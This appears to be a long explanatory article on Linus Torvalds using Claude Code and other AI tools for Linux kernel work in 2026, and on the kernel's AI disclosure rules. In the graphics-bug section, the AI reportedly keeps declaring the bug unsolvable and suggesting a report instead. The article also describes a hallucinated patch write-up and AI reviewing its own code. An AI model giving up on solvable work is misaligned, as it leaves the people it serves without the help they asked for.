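It is harder to judge whether the change is worth making at all. Chinner and Dickins objected in 2025 to adding a shortcut for such a specialised workload, even though that patch affected almost nothing else. The October series goes further by changing how the kernel frees memory for everyone, to help programs whose threads read the same folio at the same time. In its favour, it gives readers a general guarantee that Shutsemau's patch could not. Other parts of the kernel might eventually use that guarantee to do without references of their own, though nobody has yet shown that they would.

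### Whether the series was merged

The series had almost certainly not entered mainline as of early December 2026. In the last news report to describe its status directly, on 16 October, Tom's Hardware still called it a development branch. Linux 7.3 came out two days later, and a redesign of this kind had no realistic chance of being merged in that time.

The next opportunity to merge the patches was the Linux 7.4 merge window, as the Japanese software blog ソフトアンテナ noted on 13 October in *Linus TorvaldsがClaude Codeを実戦投入。Linuxカーネルの大規模性能改善に着手*. That window closed with 7.4-rc1 around 1 November. The mainline log of the Linux kernel (2026) shows no patch from the series among the last 100 commits before 7.4-rc1. Torvalds merged most of those commits in the final few days of the window.

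This doesn't rule out an earlier merge. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) counts 2,294 meaningful commits in the week of 19 October, so a small patch series could easily go unnoticed. But the branch had already been in the news in several languages, and merging its code into the official kernel would have been a bigger story, yet no report of a merge is known.

Torvalds's schedule also makes a merge unlikely. In his 8 November announcement, *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) called 7.4-rc1 the largest ever. He wrote that he had put off a batch of automated edits, mostly one or two lines each, because he didn't want to deal with them while travelling. He probably didn't finish and merge a difficult change to memory management in the same two weeks. The announcement does not mention the branch.

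Linux 7.4 should come out in the second half of December if the cycle is the usual length. The next merge window opens immediately afterward, and a change accepted then would be in a finished release in late February or March 2027.

To get that far by the normal route, Torvalds or somebody else would have to email the series for review and persuade Wilcox, who maintains the page cache, and Morton, who would send it on. They would also have to properly fix the accounting of queued pages and get the missing tests to pass. Reviewers would probably also want results from large servers, for both short reads and workloads that constantly replace what is in the cache. The patches would then normally spend some weeks in linux-next, where they would be tested on other developers' machines. None of these steps is known to have begun, which leaves little time before the December window.

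## What Torvalds has handed to AI and what he kept

Anyone who takes the series further will be working with code that Torvalds did not type himself. According to Rudra, the commit message credits Claude Code, working under his direction, with almost everything except the measurements. The message does not account for every step, though. Divided by task, the work looks roughly like this:

| Task | Who did it |
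| --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Torvalds, who had discussed it since 2024 |
| Design | Uncertain; Torvalds and other developers already had the main ideas |
| Code | Claude Code |
| Test programs | Claude Code |
| Review | Claude Code; Torvalds may or may not have read every line |
| Explanation | Claude Code drafted the commit message, and Torvalds presumably edited it |
| Measurement | Torvalds, though Claude Code may have started some of the runs |
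| Decision to publish | Torvalds |

Claude Code drafted the message that contains this account, so a phrase such as "my machine" could be Torvalds's wording or Claude Code's. He published the message under his name and presumably agrees with it, but it is not a record he kept while working.

The review is the weakest part of the arrangement, because Claude Code was checking its own code. If the model got a rule about folios wrong while writing the patches, it could easily make the same mistake while reviewing them. The review was still useful. Some entries in the list of problems, such as the missing 32-bit builds, only record work that nobody had done, but the list also includes a real design fault in the accounting of queued pages, which takes some analysis to describe.

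### What "direction" could include

The October patches combine two ideas Torvalds already had, delayed freeing and copying straight into the program's memory. He could have explained the whole design to Claude Code in a few sentences and left it to find all the places in the kernel that had to change.

Claude Code could also have proposed the design. The mailing-list discussions are public, so they may have been in the model's training data, and Claude Code can look up web pages while it works. A request to stop readers from competing for the counter might have been enough to produce the design. Even then, the design would have come from known ideas, and Torvalds would have had to judge whether it was a good choice. He was unusually well placed to do that because he had argued about the details with Hildenbrand, Dickins and others a year earlier.

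The smaller decisions are more likely to be Claude Code's. Someone could ask for delayed freeing without specifying that the safety valve should take effect at 1,024 pages per CPU. Other decisions, such as the changes that followed the failed 2 GB test, probably came out of testing, but it is unclear from the press accounts who noticed that failure or worked out the fix.

Much of the difficulty in a change like this comes between having the idea and writing the code, in working out which existing code relies on a folio being free as soon as its count reaches zero. It is not known how Torvalds and Claude Code shared that work, so knowing who had the idea and who typed the code is a poor guide to who did most of the engineering.

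### A visualizer, a web app and a loudspeaker

Torvalds's first known use of AI to write code was in AudioNoise, a hobby project he published in January 2026. TechSpot reports that AudioNoise grew out of GuitarPedal, an older project in which he builds effects pedals to learn about analog circuits.

Most of AudioNoise is sound-processing code in C, but Torvalds had Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, write a Python visualizer for audio samples. Willison (2026) quotes his explanation that he knew more about analog filters than about Python, "and that's not saying much". He first searched the web and imitated what he found, then "cut out the middle-man", meaning himself. He called this vibe coding, which means telling an AI what software to make and reading little or none of the code. The risk was small because a mistake in the visualizer would affect only the display.

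GuitarPedal also came to involve AI. The pedal used to have a small screen and two knobs, which made adjusting 17 effects tedious. In *GuitarPedal*, Torvalds admits that he is not known for designing good user interfaces. He reduced the pedal to one knob and one footswitch, and moved the detailed settings to a web page that communicates with the pedal over USB. Torvalds explained in *WebMIDI screenshot* (2026) that the page gets the list of effects and settings from the pedal, so it does not need a new version whenever he adds an effect.

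Torvalds gave this as his example in Prague when he said that he uses AI "to do the things that I'm bad at". According to Rudra, he had written an interface in C, wanted something more modern and tried AI. Neither the project's README nor his August commit message about the web page mentions AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the page an AI wrote.

He was more specific on 3 September, when he merged a new cabinet simulation "with Opus", a line of Claude models from Anthropic. An amplifier's speaker cabinet changes a guitar's sound, and players who use headphones often want a pedal to imitate that effect. Torvalds didn't like his existing simulation, partly because it left too much harsh "fizz" in distorted sounds. The new one calculates how the speaker's voice coil, which drives the cone, would move.

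Opus worked out approximate values for several kinds of real cabinet. Torvalds thought the result sounded better, but said he doesn't play guitar and that his idea of better might be "complete garbage". Someone else would have to judge whether it sounded like a real cabinet.

Six of the nine commits in the merge concern the project's validation tools, so Torvalds did not simply trust the code. One tool compiles the pedal's audio code as an ordinary computer program, letting a developer send the same recording through the program and the pedal and compare the results. The comparison can show that the pedal does the calculation correctly, but not that the calculation describes a real speaker. Torvalds left that part to Opus and could not judge it himself.

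The merge also shows that Torvalds was using a Claude model five weeks before the page-cache branch. Opus is a reasonable guess for October too, but he could have switched models by then.

### The black screen

The August bug affected Torvalds's own computer, which has an Intel graphics card with 16 GiB of memory. The screen stayed black every time he started the machine from cold.

The card reserves part of its memory for data about compression. Intel's Xe driver reads the address where the reserved area begins and lets other software use everything below it. Before doing so, the driver rounded the address up to a multiple of 128 KiB. Torvalds's commit message in the Linux kernel log gives the two values in hexadecimal:

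- The reserved area began at `0x3fafff800`.
- The driver rounded this up to `0x3fb000000`, which is 2,048 bytes higher.

The driver therefore treated 2,048 bytes as free memory while the compression hardware was still writing to them. On each cold start, the graphics software happened to use those bytes for a page table, which the card uses to find data in memory. The compression hardware overwrote an entry in the table, the first drawing command failed, and the login manager kept restarting the desktop. Restarting the login manager by hand fixed the problem because the graphics software then put the next table somewhere else.

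The fix was to round down to a multiple of 4 KiB instead, which on this card takes exactly one page out of use. Torvalds called it "basically a one-liner", but the patch also replaced a faulty check. The old check compared the rounded address with another multiple of 128 KiB, and the two matched exactly when the rounding had done harm, so the check always passed in the one case it was meant to catch.

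Finding the line took 24 debugging patches and 18 boots. The AI wrote the debugging code and analysed its output. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* says Torvalds guided the process, and his note suggests that much of this guidance was refusing to stop. Several times the AI answered that the problem could not be solved and that they should write a report about it instead, and Torvalds suspected that the people who trained it were less stubborn than he is.

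It's FOSS argues that someone who did not understand the code would have accepted that answer and given up. That is probably true of most people, although a less expert user might have made considerable progress through stubbornness alone. The bug appeared at every cold start, so each added piece of debugging code was certain to produce new evidence. Expertise would have helped more in choosing worthwhile experiments, and the note doesn't record how often Torvalds chose them himself.

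The AI also wrote the explanation in the commit message. Torvalds added his own comments in square brackets and signed them, so readers can see where the AI's text ends. He did not say whether he or the AI wrote the final correction.

### Sparse and the 18 keys

In September Torvalds talked about AI in connection with sparse, a tool he created to find mistakes in kernel code that an ordinary compiler misses. Brown presents his remarks as an example of fairly heavy use of language models. Torvalds estimated that he had last really worked on sparse in September 2006. Josh Triplett took it over, and Chris Li and Luc Van Oostenryck maintained it later. An AI that can read the whole program would help someone returning after 20 years, even the author of the first version, but exactly what Torvalds had it do is not known.

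A branch called `assoc-array-fixes` appeared a day after the page-cache branch. It deals with the kernel's associative array, a data structure from 2013 for looking up objects by an index key. The kernel uses it for keyrings, which hold passwords, encryption keys and similar items for programs. Nils Ollrogge had reported a bug in the array code. The work on the branch split up the old code so that it could be tested outside the kernel, and the tests confirmed the reported bug and exposed three more.

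Testing outside the kernel suits a coding agent well. An ordinary program can insert and delete millions of keys and compare the results with a simple list. If it crashes, the agent can fix the code and rerun it immediately, whereas each round of debugging the graphics bug had required a reboot. GuitarPedal's validation tool similarly runs the pedal's code without the pedal.

The fixes come with an example that has 18 keys. That number makes sense given the kernel's documentation, in *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*, which describes a tree with 16 slots per node. At each level, the kernel chooses a slot using four bits of the index key, or one hexadecimal digit, which can have 16 values. The kernel stores keys in a node's spare slots and creates another level only when the node is full.

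If every index key in the example starts with `a7`, the tree can grow like this:

1. The first 16 keys, which all start with `a7c`, fill the first node.
2. The 17th key also starts with `a7c`, and there is no slot left. Dividing the keys by their first digit would not separate them, so the kernel creates a shortcut that skips the digits they share. It distributes the keys among new nodes after the shortcut.
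3. The 18th key starts with `a7d`. The kernel has to compare it with the digits in the shortcut, notice the difference at the third digit and create a new branch there.

By this account, the 17th key is enough to force a split, so an example meant only to force one would not need 18. The 18th is the first key the kernel adds after the split, and a mistake in comparing it with the shortcut would put it in the wrong branch. This is an inference from the documentation, and the actual example may involve a different fault.

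However, Bommarito (2026), in *assoc_array*, did trace a mistake of this kind to the original code, where the kernel could treat a shortcut as matching a key that differed from it. Michael Bommarito credited Claude Opus 4.8 with helping on the patch, so Torvalds was not the first to use Claude on this code. The patch belonged to a set of three from July, and Sakkinen (2026), in *keys*, quotes Bommarito's warning that a user without special privileges could make the kernel write outside a node while splitting it. The four October bugs may overlap with those the July patches addressed.

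Accidents of this sort should be rare, because most keyrings hold only a few keys and the index starts with a hash, a number calculated from each key's details that is unlikely to share many digits with the others. That may be why the faults survived for 13 years. But a hostile user could look for descriptions that produce similar hashes, which may be why the faults were still worth fixing.

### Whether he uses AI for what he is bad at

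The remark in Prague fits the hobby projects well. Torvalds knows little Python, is by his own account a weak interface designer, and can't tell a good guitar sound from a bad one.

Lack of expertise is a poor explanation for Torvalds's use of AI in kernel work. He has debugged kernels for 35 years and created sparse, and in August he gave the AI the repetitive part of a job he could have done himself. The page cache is an even clearer case. He had already written a working sketch for the same problem and could explain the existing rules from memory, so not knowing how to write the code is unlikely to be why he used Claude Code there.

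Torvalds was most likely talking about the pedal project when he used the phrase "bad at", and not giving a general rule, because Rudra reports the remark together with the pedal's interface. He may also have meant the phrase more loosely, to include work he lacks the patience for. That could cover writing test programs and long commit messages, or testing every path through somebody else's data structure.

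Lack of time better explains why Torvalds used AI for the kernel work, since a project like the page-cache series would normally take an experienced developer weeks. With Claude Code, he could return to a problem he had earlier left to others.

The two kinds of work also differ in how well he can check the result. He couldn't judge the cabinet simulation, but a poor one does no damage. In the kernel, where a mistake could expose one user's data to another, he mostly gave AI tasks whose results he could assess. He could tell whether the graphics fix worked by checking whether the black screen was gone. The page-cache series is harder to assess, even for him, because a speed test would not reveal a thread that reads reused memory once in a billion reads.

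### In what sense October's patch was his first

The graphics fix came about seven weeks before the patches that Tom's Hardware called Torvalds's first, and unlike them, it reached the official kernel. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) quotes a Phoronix report that he had merged it for Linux 7.3 and marked it for older, stable versions.

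In October, Torvalds published a series of kernel patches and credited an AI with writing the code, the first time he is known to have done so. In August, the AI had written 24 patches' worth of debugging code that users never received. Only a corrected line, a better check and the AI's explanation went into Linux. If the AI also wrote the correction, Torvalds had already published a little AI-written kernel code before October, and October was the first time he published a substantial amount.

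Torvalds apparently added the August commit to mainline himself, and it lists no reviewer. That is easier to defend for a small fix whose effect he could see on his own screen. He could have done the same with the eight October patches, but he left them on a branch with "llm" in its name.

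## How the kernel credits AI help and who answers for the code

Kernel developers normally use tags, short lines at the end of a commit message, rather than branch names to record that an AI wrote something. The Signed-off-by tag names the people responsible for a change. For most of 2026, the kernel's rules also required an Assisted-by tag when an AI had helped. Maintainers agreed to drop that requirement on 8 October, two days before Torvalds made his commit.

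### What a person certifies by signing

Every patch needs a line of the form `Signed-off-by: Name <email>`. By adding it, a person accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that Torvalds introduced in 2004, after the software company SCO had sued IBM and alleged that Linux contained its code. The signer certifies one of the following:

- The signer wrote the code, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
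- The code builds on earlier work, and as far as the signer knows, the licence of that work allows the signer to submit it.
- The code came directly from somebody who had certified it, and the signer has not changed it.

The signer also agrees that the project may keep the contribution and the signature in a permanent public record.

A patch collects signatures on its way into Linux. For example, a July 2026 patch in Corbet (2026), *coding-assistants*, is signed by its author, Christian Brauner, and then by Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer, who had applied it to a branch. Three Reviewed-by tags between the two signatures name people who had read and approved the patch.

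The DCO concerns where code comes from, not whether it works. By custom, the signer also answers reviewers' questions and fixes what breaks, and maintainers lose patience with people who don't.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). A program has no legal standing to make that promise and can't be held to it. The person who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own Signed-off-by tag and take full responsibility. The review requirement goes beyond the DCO, which doesn't require the signer to have read the code.

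Nobody can tell from the finished commit whether a developer or a coding agent added the Signed-off-by line. Git adds the line if run with the right option, and both can run Git.

### How the AI policy came about

In July 2025, *docs: submitting-patches* (Gilbert, 2025) proposed that developers disclose automatically generated code in the commit message. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the kernel's development infrastructure, was not sure this was right. Developers had long added generated documentation and tests without having to disclose it.

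That November, Dave Hansen posted draft guidelines on tools of every kind and said they contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules". Torvalds wanted the same approach. Brown quotes him as saying that the rule should just be about tooling and should not treat AI "as anything special at all". He accepted that AI could make the result "potentially much more subtle", but didn't think this was a new issue.

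At the Maintainers Summit late that year, Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) summarises it: a human had to be accountable for every patch, developers had to disclose their tools, and purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it.

These discussions produced two documents. Hansen's guidelines, dated 19 January 2026 in the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst* (2026), were the joint work of the Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers that advises the Linux Foundation. Levin wrote the separate policy on AI assistants. Torvalds merged it on 10 February, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* (2026), and it shipped with Linux 7.0. The kernel therefore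 has both the general rule Torvalds had asked for and a special rule for AI, which he had argued against.

Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should understand their entire submission and be ready to answer review comments. They should also state in cover letters and changelogs which tools they used, except for trivial changes and menial tasks.

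These guidelines let maintainers treat a tool-assisted series like any other, ask for extra testing, give it lower priority or reject it without detailed review, as TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* explains. Even when a contributor follows every rule, the response can therefore vary from one maintainer to another.

The AI policy added the tag. In the first version, it had to name the tool and the exact model, as in this example:

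`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The last two names are conventional tools for finding mistakes in code. The policy said contributions "should" carry the tag, weaker wording than the "must not" it applied to AI signatures.

### Why the tag did not last

Levin was already using the tag in December 2025, before the policy entered mainline. One such patch, for a race in filesystem code, named Claude Opus 4.5 in its tag. Another developer thanked Levin for the detailed write-up. Wilcox replied that the tag was the important line, and that Levin had produced a "very convincingly worded writeup that's hallucinated". Levin answered that the patch had taken a few hours of work to unblock testing, and linked to a test log. Wilcox had reason to be suspicious because of the tag, but could not tell from the tag alone whether the explanation was wrong.

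By July 2026 several developers wanted to change the rule. Brauner complained that naming models gave free advertising to proprietary software companies. Ts'o pointed out that some developers might be using unreleased products whose names were not public. Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, partly because many people ignored it.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, objected. He didn't care about the model's name but wanted a "signal" that somebody had used an LLM so he could review the patch accordingly. In Corbet's experience, many contributors left the tag out because they didn't know the rule. Vlastimil Babka, quoted in a reply by Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that nobody could enforce the rule, since contributors could deny having used AI.

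Hildenbrand found the tag of little help in daily work because reviewers couldn't tell from it how an author had used an LLM or, if the tag was missing, whether the author had used one at all. Hildenbrand suggested adding a comment that described the use, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let each subsystem's maintainers ask for what they needed.

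The compromise was to shorten the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Corbet was nervous about applying even that change without a consensus, and said at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before accepting them. The short form was in the documentation by September.

The requirement lasted only a few weeks. After the summit in Prague on 8 October, Levin posted a patch to remove it, and Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The change was still pending on 16 October. By 5 November, the section on attribution was gone from the Linux kernel documentation.

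Slashdot's headline *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is misleading because the proposal did not change the general guidelines on generated content, which still ask for disclosure. Maintainers at the summit still wanted to know how a patch was made, but preferred to read it in the cover letter.

A cover letter is an email, and Git doesn't store it automatically. The change makes little difference to reviewers, but someone who traces a fault to a commit five years later will have to find the original email to learn whether an AI wrote the code. Memory management is a partial exception, because Morton usually copies the cover letter's text into the first commit of a series.

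### How many commits carried the tag

In early September, TNW noted that anyone could count the Assisted-by tags in Git but nobody had published a number. Levin's revised proposal included one in October. Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3 up to rc7, or roughly 1,850, had the tag.

The true share of commits made with AI help is probably much higher than the tagged share. It would be 20% if contributors tagged half of their AI-assisted commits, and 40% if they tagged a quarter. Nobody knows which is closer, because the tags are the only systematic record of AI use.

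A developer might add the same tag whether an LLM polished the commit message or wrote the entire patch, so the 10% isn't a share of AI-written code either. It can't be compared with, say, a company's estimate of how much of its code an AI writes.

Counts for earlier releases are even less reliable. In March 2026, Levin (2026) reported in *checkpatch* that the kernel's patch-checking script did not recognise the tag. The script warned of a non-standard signature and flagged the AI tool's name as an invalid email address. A contributor who ran the script before submitting might well have removed the tag to clear the error.

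### Three ways of using AI

In the July discussion, one participant asked how much AI help should require a tag and listed example levels, starting with an LLM writing the whole patch from a single request. The policy never set a threshold, and it prescribed the same tag for very different kinds of work, as the table shows. The last column adapts a longer format that Ryabitsev had been trying out, in which the developer lists what the LLM did.

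| Use of AI | Tag in September 2026 | With the tasks listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI finds a bug, and a person writes the fix | `Assisted-by: LLM` | `Assisted-by: LLM [triage]` |
| AI writes code that a person has fully reviewed | `Assisted-by: LLM` | `Assisted-by: LLM [codegen]` |
| AI writes the code and tests, and reviews them | `Assisted-by: LLM` | `Assisted-by: LLM [codegen, tests, review]` |

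When an AI has only found the bug, the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the bug is real. The Linux kernel documentation warns that many unverified reports turn out to be invalid, and tells AI assistants to try to create a reproducer, a program or procedure that triggers the fault. A working reproducer is better evidence than any tag. The short tag may even misdirect reviewers' suspicion to the fix, which a person wrote. The documentation discourages this division of labour and requires the AI to write a fix as well, on the grounds that the model still has its reasoning from the search available.

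Neither form of the tag shows whether a person has fully reviewed AI-written code. The signature is supposed to imply that they have, but it looks the same on a patch the submitter barely read. A reviewer can learn more by asking the submitter questions. For example, someone who understands a patch to the page cache should be able to explain why it checks the valid-data flag before the file size, and what would go wrong in the opposite order. But good answers are weaker evidence than they used to be, because a contributor can send back the AI's answer.

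When an AI writes, tests and reviews a patch, its tests and review can rest on the same mistake as its code. For example, if a model writes code on the wrong assumption that the kernel can't split a folio during a read, it may also write a test that never splits one. The longer tag would at least show that the same kind of tool was used for all three, but not whether a second model or a person checked the result.

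### The credit in the October branch

Torvalds's eight patches are close to the last of these cases. News reports quote his message but not its tags, so it is not known whether the commits carry `Assisted-by` or even his own `Signed-off-by`. On 10 October the written policy still asked for `Assisted-by: LLM`, although the summit had already decided to remove it.

His prose gives more information than that tag would have, because it lists the tasks Claude Code did. It also names the product, though the July change had made that unnecessary. It omits the model's version, which the February policy would have required.

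The duty to review all AI-generated code applies to contributions, and an experimental branch arguably isn't one. Much of the coverage mentioned only the branch, but Torvalds also submitted a version of the work as a series of ten patches on Tuesday 13 October, according to Slashdot, which cites a report by The New Stack. Other developers reviewed the patches in public, found a race condition and raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory.

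Claude Code's own review had evidently not removed the race. It is unclear whether the race was already in the eight patches or the later changes introduced it.

Torvalds then handed further development to Shutsemau, who had written the 2025 patch for short reads. To submit a new version, Shutsemau will have to sign it and answer for design choices that came out of Torvalds's sessions with Claude Code. Kernel developers often take over each other's work, but they can usually ask the author why a line is there. Torvalds can explain what he asked for, but he may not be able to explain every choice in the code Claude Code generated.

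### Copyright

Linux is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to offer its source code on the same terms. Developers can enforce this because they hold copyright in their code. US copyright law protects only what humans create, and the US Copyright Office generally doesn't consider someone the author of an AI's output just because they prompted it.

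LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that removing the tag could make the GPL unenforceable in the United States. The Copyright Office tells people who register a work containing AI-generated text to claim only the parts that humans wrote. According to the post, if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel those are, nobody can claim copyright in it, and companies can make it proprietary.

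This argument goes too far. Most of Linux is older than these tools, and a company that ships the kernel needs permission for all the human-written code, even if other parts are free for anyone to use. Contributors also keep the copyright in their own work and should know which parts they wrote. The tag never marked individual lines, so it would have been poor evidence of who wrote what. The argument is stronger for a new driver that an AI wrote almost entirely, since a company might be able to copy that driver without following the GPL.

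A model might also reproduce code that belongs to someone else. The policy makes the submitter responsible for this too, but submitters can't reliably recognise code copied from a program they have never seen. The risk is probably small for the October patches, because few other programs contain code for managing Linux folios, and code copied from the kernel itself would nearly always have a compatible licence.

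## The argument over whether AI is just another tool for kernel work

Torvalds argued against a separate AI policy in 2025, and he still thinks the kernel should treat AI like any other tool. His argument is roughly this:

1. Developers should judge a tool by its results.
2. Whoever submits a patch is responsible for it, whatever tools they used.
3. AI therefore needs no special treatment, and people who dislike it shouldn't stop others from using it.

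The conclusion also depends on reviewers being able to judge the results without too much work, an assumption he seldom states. This is true of a compiler, which follows fixed rules, so nobody has to read its output line by line. A language model can produce a convincing patch that is wrong, and a person has to catch the error. Several objections concern this difference. Others question whether a signature makes anyone responsible in practice, or whether "results" should include harm outside the kernel.

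### How his opinion changed

Rudra recalls that in 2024 Torvalds called the AI industry "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality". According to TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away*, he also expected that it would take five years to see what AI was really useful for. In November 2025, according to Brown, he told other developers that AI was "just another tool", though one that would change society and make some people a lot of money.

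Torvalds made his strongest statement in July 2026, in a discussion that PC Gamer's *It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either* traces to Sashiko, the AI service that reviews kernel patches. He wrote that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who had a problem with that could fork it (start a separate version from the same code) or walk away. In the extract that Willison (2026) published, Torvalds said AI's usefulness might not have been clear even a year earlier but was no longer in question. He left other questions open, such as the economics of AI. TechSpot also quotes him calling AI a "somewhat painful tool", because it adds to maintainers' work and keeps finding embarrassing bugs.

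Between 2024 and 2026, Torvalds changed only his opinion of AI's results. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on that opinion, because AI can be a tool whether or not it works well.

In Prague, Torvalds said he used to think AI was "just not very good", but by October he found that it made programming much more enjoyable. He added that people need to be very careful with it when they are "doing something real and important". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) reproduces much of ZDNet's report of his remarks.

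He also defended vibe coding, mainly for beginners. When he started programming around 1981, computers were simple enough to understand, and a beginner's program did not look much worse than the ones people bought. Today beginners compare their work with polished professional software and struggle to see their own as worthwhile. With AI they can make something that feels relevant, and Torvalds likes the idea of it as a "gateway drug" to programming.

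### Reporting, reviewing and writing

Developers use AI for kernel work in at least three ways, each of which creates work for different people, though people on both sides of the argument often talk about "AI in the kernel" as one thing.

| Use | What the AI produces | Who has to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | A claim that existing code contains a bug | The maintainer of that code |
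| Reviewing | Comments on a proposed patch | The patch's author, and often a maintainer |
| Writing | A new patch | The person submitting it, then the reviewers |

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about bug reports and the fixes that follow. In May, Torvalds complained about developers who used AI to find bugs and reported them without a fix, which Neowin said dumped extra work on a few people. Many reports were duplicates because different people had run similar tools on the same code. A week later, at 7.1-rc5, he complained about late fixes, calling many of them "totally trivial stuff", and said he would become "a bit more hardnosed" about them.

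These complaints show a gap in the idea that people remain responsible. A developer has to sign a patch but not a bug report, so someone can send 50 reports and never answer a question about any of them.

In August the fixes reached a volume that Torvalds called "the new normal". According to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026), he thought 7.2-rc6 was the biggest sixth release candidate in years by number of commits. By one count, rc7, released on 9 August, had more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors. In the announcement, which Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* quotes, he attributed many of them to "review by various AI tools" and said nothing looked particularly scary.

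This is good evidence that AI is useful for finding bugs, but much weaker evidence about AI-written code. TechRadar says that people write the fixes, but the announcement doesn't say who wrote them, and Phoronix noted a lot of AI patches in networking that week. Greg Kroah-Hartman estimated in August that at least a third of the security findings from even the best tools were wrong or harmful. At that rate, a maintainer who receives 30 reports has to investigate all 30 to find the 20 or fewer worth fixing.

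The use of AI to write kernel patches also seems to be growing. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) counted just over 1,200 commits with the Assisted-by tag between September 2025 and late July 2026. Linux 7.3 alone had about 1,850 by its seventh release candidate. Some of the increase may only be due to more developers having learned about the tag.

### Whether the flood has peaked

When Torvalds released 7.4-rc2 on 8 November, he wrote that AI fixes had again driven much of the work. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes him as saying he would stop repeating this because "we can just take it for granted".

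He also said that BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, was now getting fixes faster than new bug reports, according to its maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but said that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn".

If so, much of the extra work could be temporary. The kernel contains a limited number of old bugs, and reports should decline once developers have fixed the ones that current tools can find. But Starovoitov's claim covers only one part of the kernel, and the backlog there could be shrinking even while reports increase, if developers are fixing bugs faster than new reports arrive. A stronger model could also find bugs that today's tools miss. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes The Register's view that this happened in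 April, when Anthropic launched its bug-finding model Mythos. Other software had a similar increase, and Microsoft's monthly count of fixed flaws rose from 206 in June to 622 in July and 974 in September.

### Cheap patches and expensive reviews

Matthew Wilcox raised a practical objection in August 2025 in *Practical use of LLMs*, a comment on the kernel news site LWN (willy, 2025). He wrote that the kernel's problem was "not that we have too few patches to review".

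Writing even a bad kernel patch used to take effort, which limited how many people sent. Now someone can generate ten in an afternoon with AI, but a reviewer still has to check whether each one is correct. Reviewers can quickly reject a patch that is obviously wrong, but when a flawed patch looks right, they may have to trace every caller of a function to find the flaw.

In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management developer, told the kernel mailing list that because of "AI-generated series" he could generally review only the areas he maintains. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026) reports that he gave up several reviewer posts. He told The Register that he used to see AI submissions about once a week, then every day, and that they now made up "half of what I see in review". *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes his view that too much time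 was already being wasted and "we're only at the start of this".

Stoakes's figure of half is an impression, not a count, and he was already a critic of AI-written code. Still, he gave up work over the problem, which suggests it is serious for him. His complaint also doesn't contradict what Torvalds had written a few days earlier about bugs in existing code, because Stoakes was talking about new patches, which people can keep generating after the old bugs are gone.

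Torvalds largely accepts that reviewing is the problem. According to InternetUA's summary of his talk in Prague, he said the main limit was how many changes people could check properly without exhausting themselves. He also complained about "mindless band-aid kind of patches", which treat a symptom without fixing the cause. He wants to make the tools less of a burden rather than exclude them.

Part of that answer is to have AI do more of the reviewing. Ted Ts'o said that Sashiko reduces his workload and finds problems human reviewers might not notice, though he warned that it could not replace them. In August, Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, described his team as "completely overwhelmed" in an email that davidgerard quoted on social media. He saw a "glimmer of hope" in Meta's help with running several frontier models on every patch, which eliminated some hallucinations. Suppose three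 models each raise a false alarm on 10% of good patches. If their mistakes were independent, at least two would raise a false alarm on the same patch only 2.8% of the time. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

AI reviews also make work for authors, which was an issue in the July argument. The forum user chgxvjh quoted one participant who expected maintainers to verify Sashiko's comments "before bothering authors". chgxvjh thought it absurd to call this a "very anti-LLM position", and the request does seem moderate. If a maintainer forwards ten comments and four are wrong, the author has to spend time disproving those four, often while worrying that the maintainer believes them.

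This weakens Torvalds's assurance that nobody is forcing developers to use AI. They can still write patches without it, but DeVault points out that contributors increasingly have to respond to AI reviews. According to InternetUA, Torvalds himself said that some maintainers expect patches to go through Sashiko before accepting them.

### Errors that tests don't reveal

Another objection is that AI-written code may go wrong in ways reviewers are bad at noticing. One LWN reader compares accepting such code to accepting patches from Jia Tan, the name used by whoever planted a backdoor that could compromise OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Nobody would welcome that person back on the promise of careful review, because review sometimes fails. A language model has no plan to deceive anyone, but the reader argues that its mistakes are unlike those of a well-meaning human, so experienced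 reviewers' knowledge of where people usually slip up may not help them.

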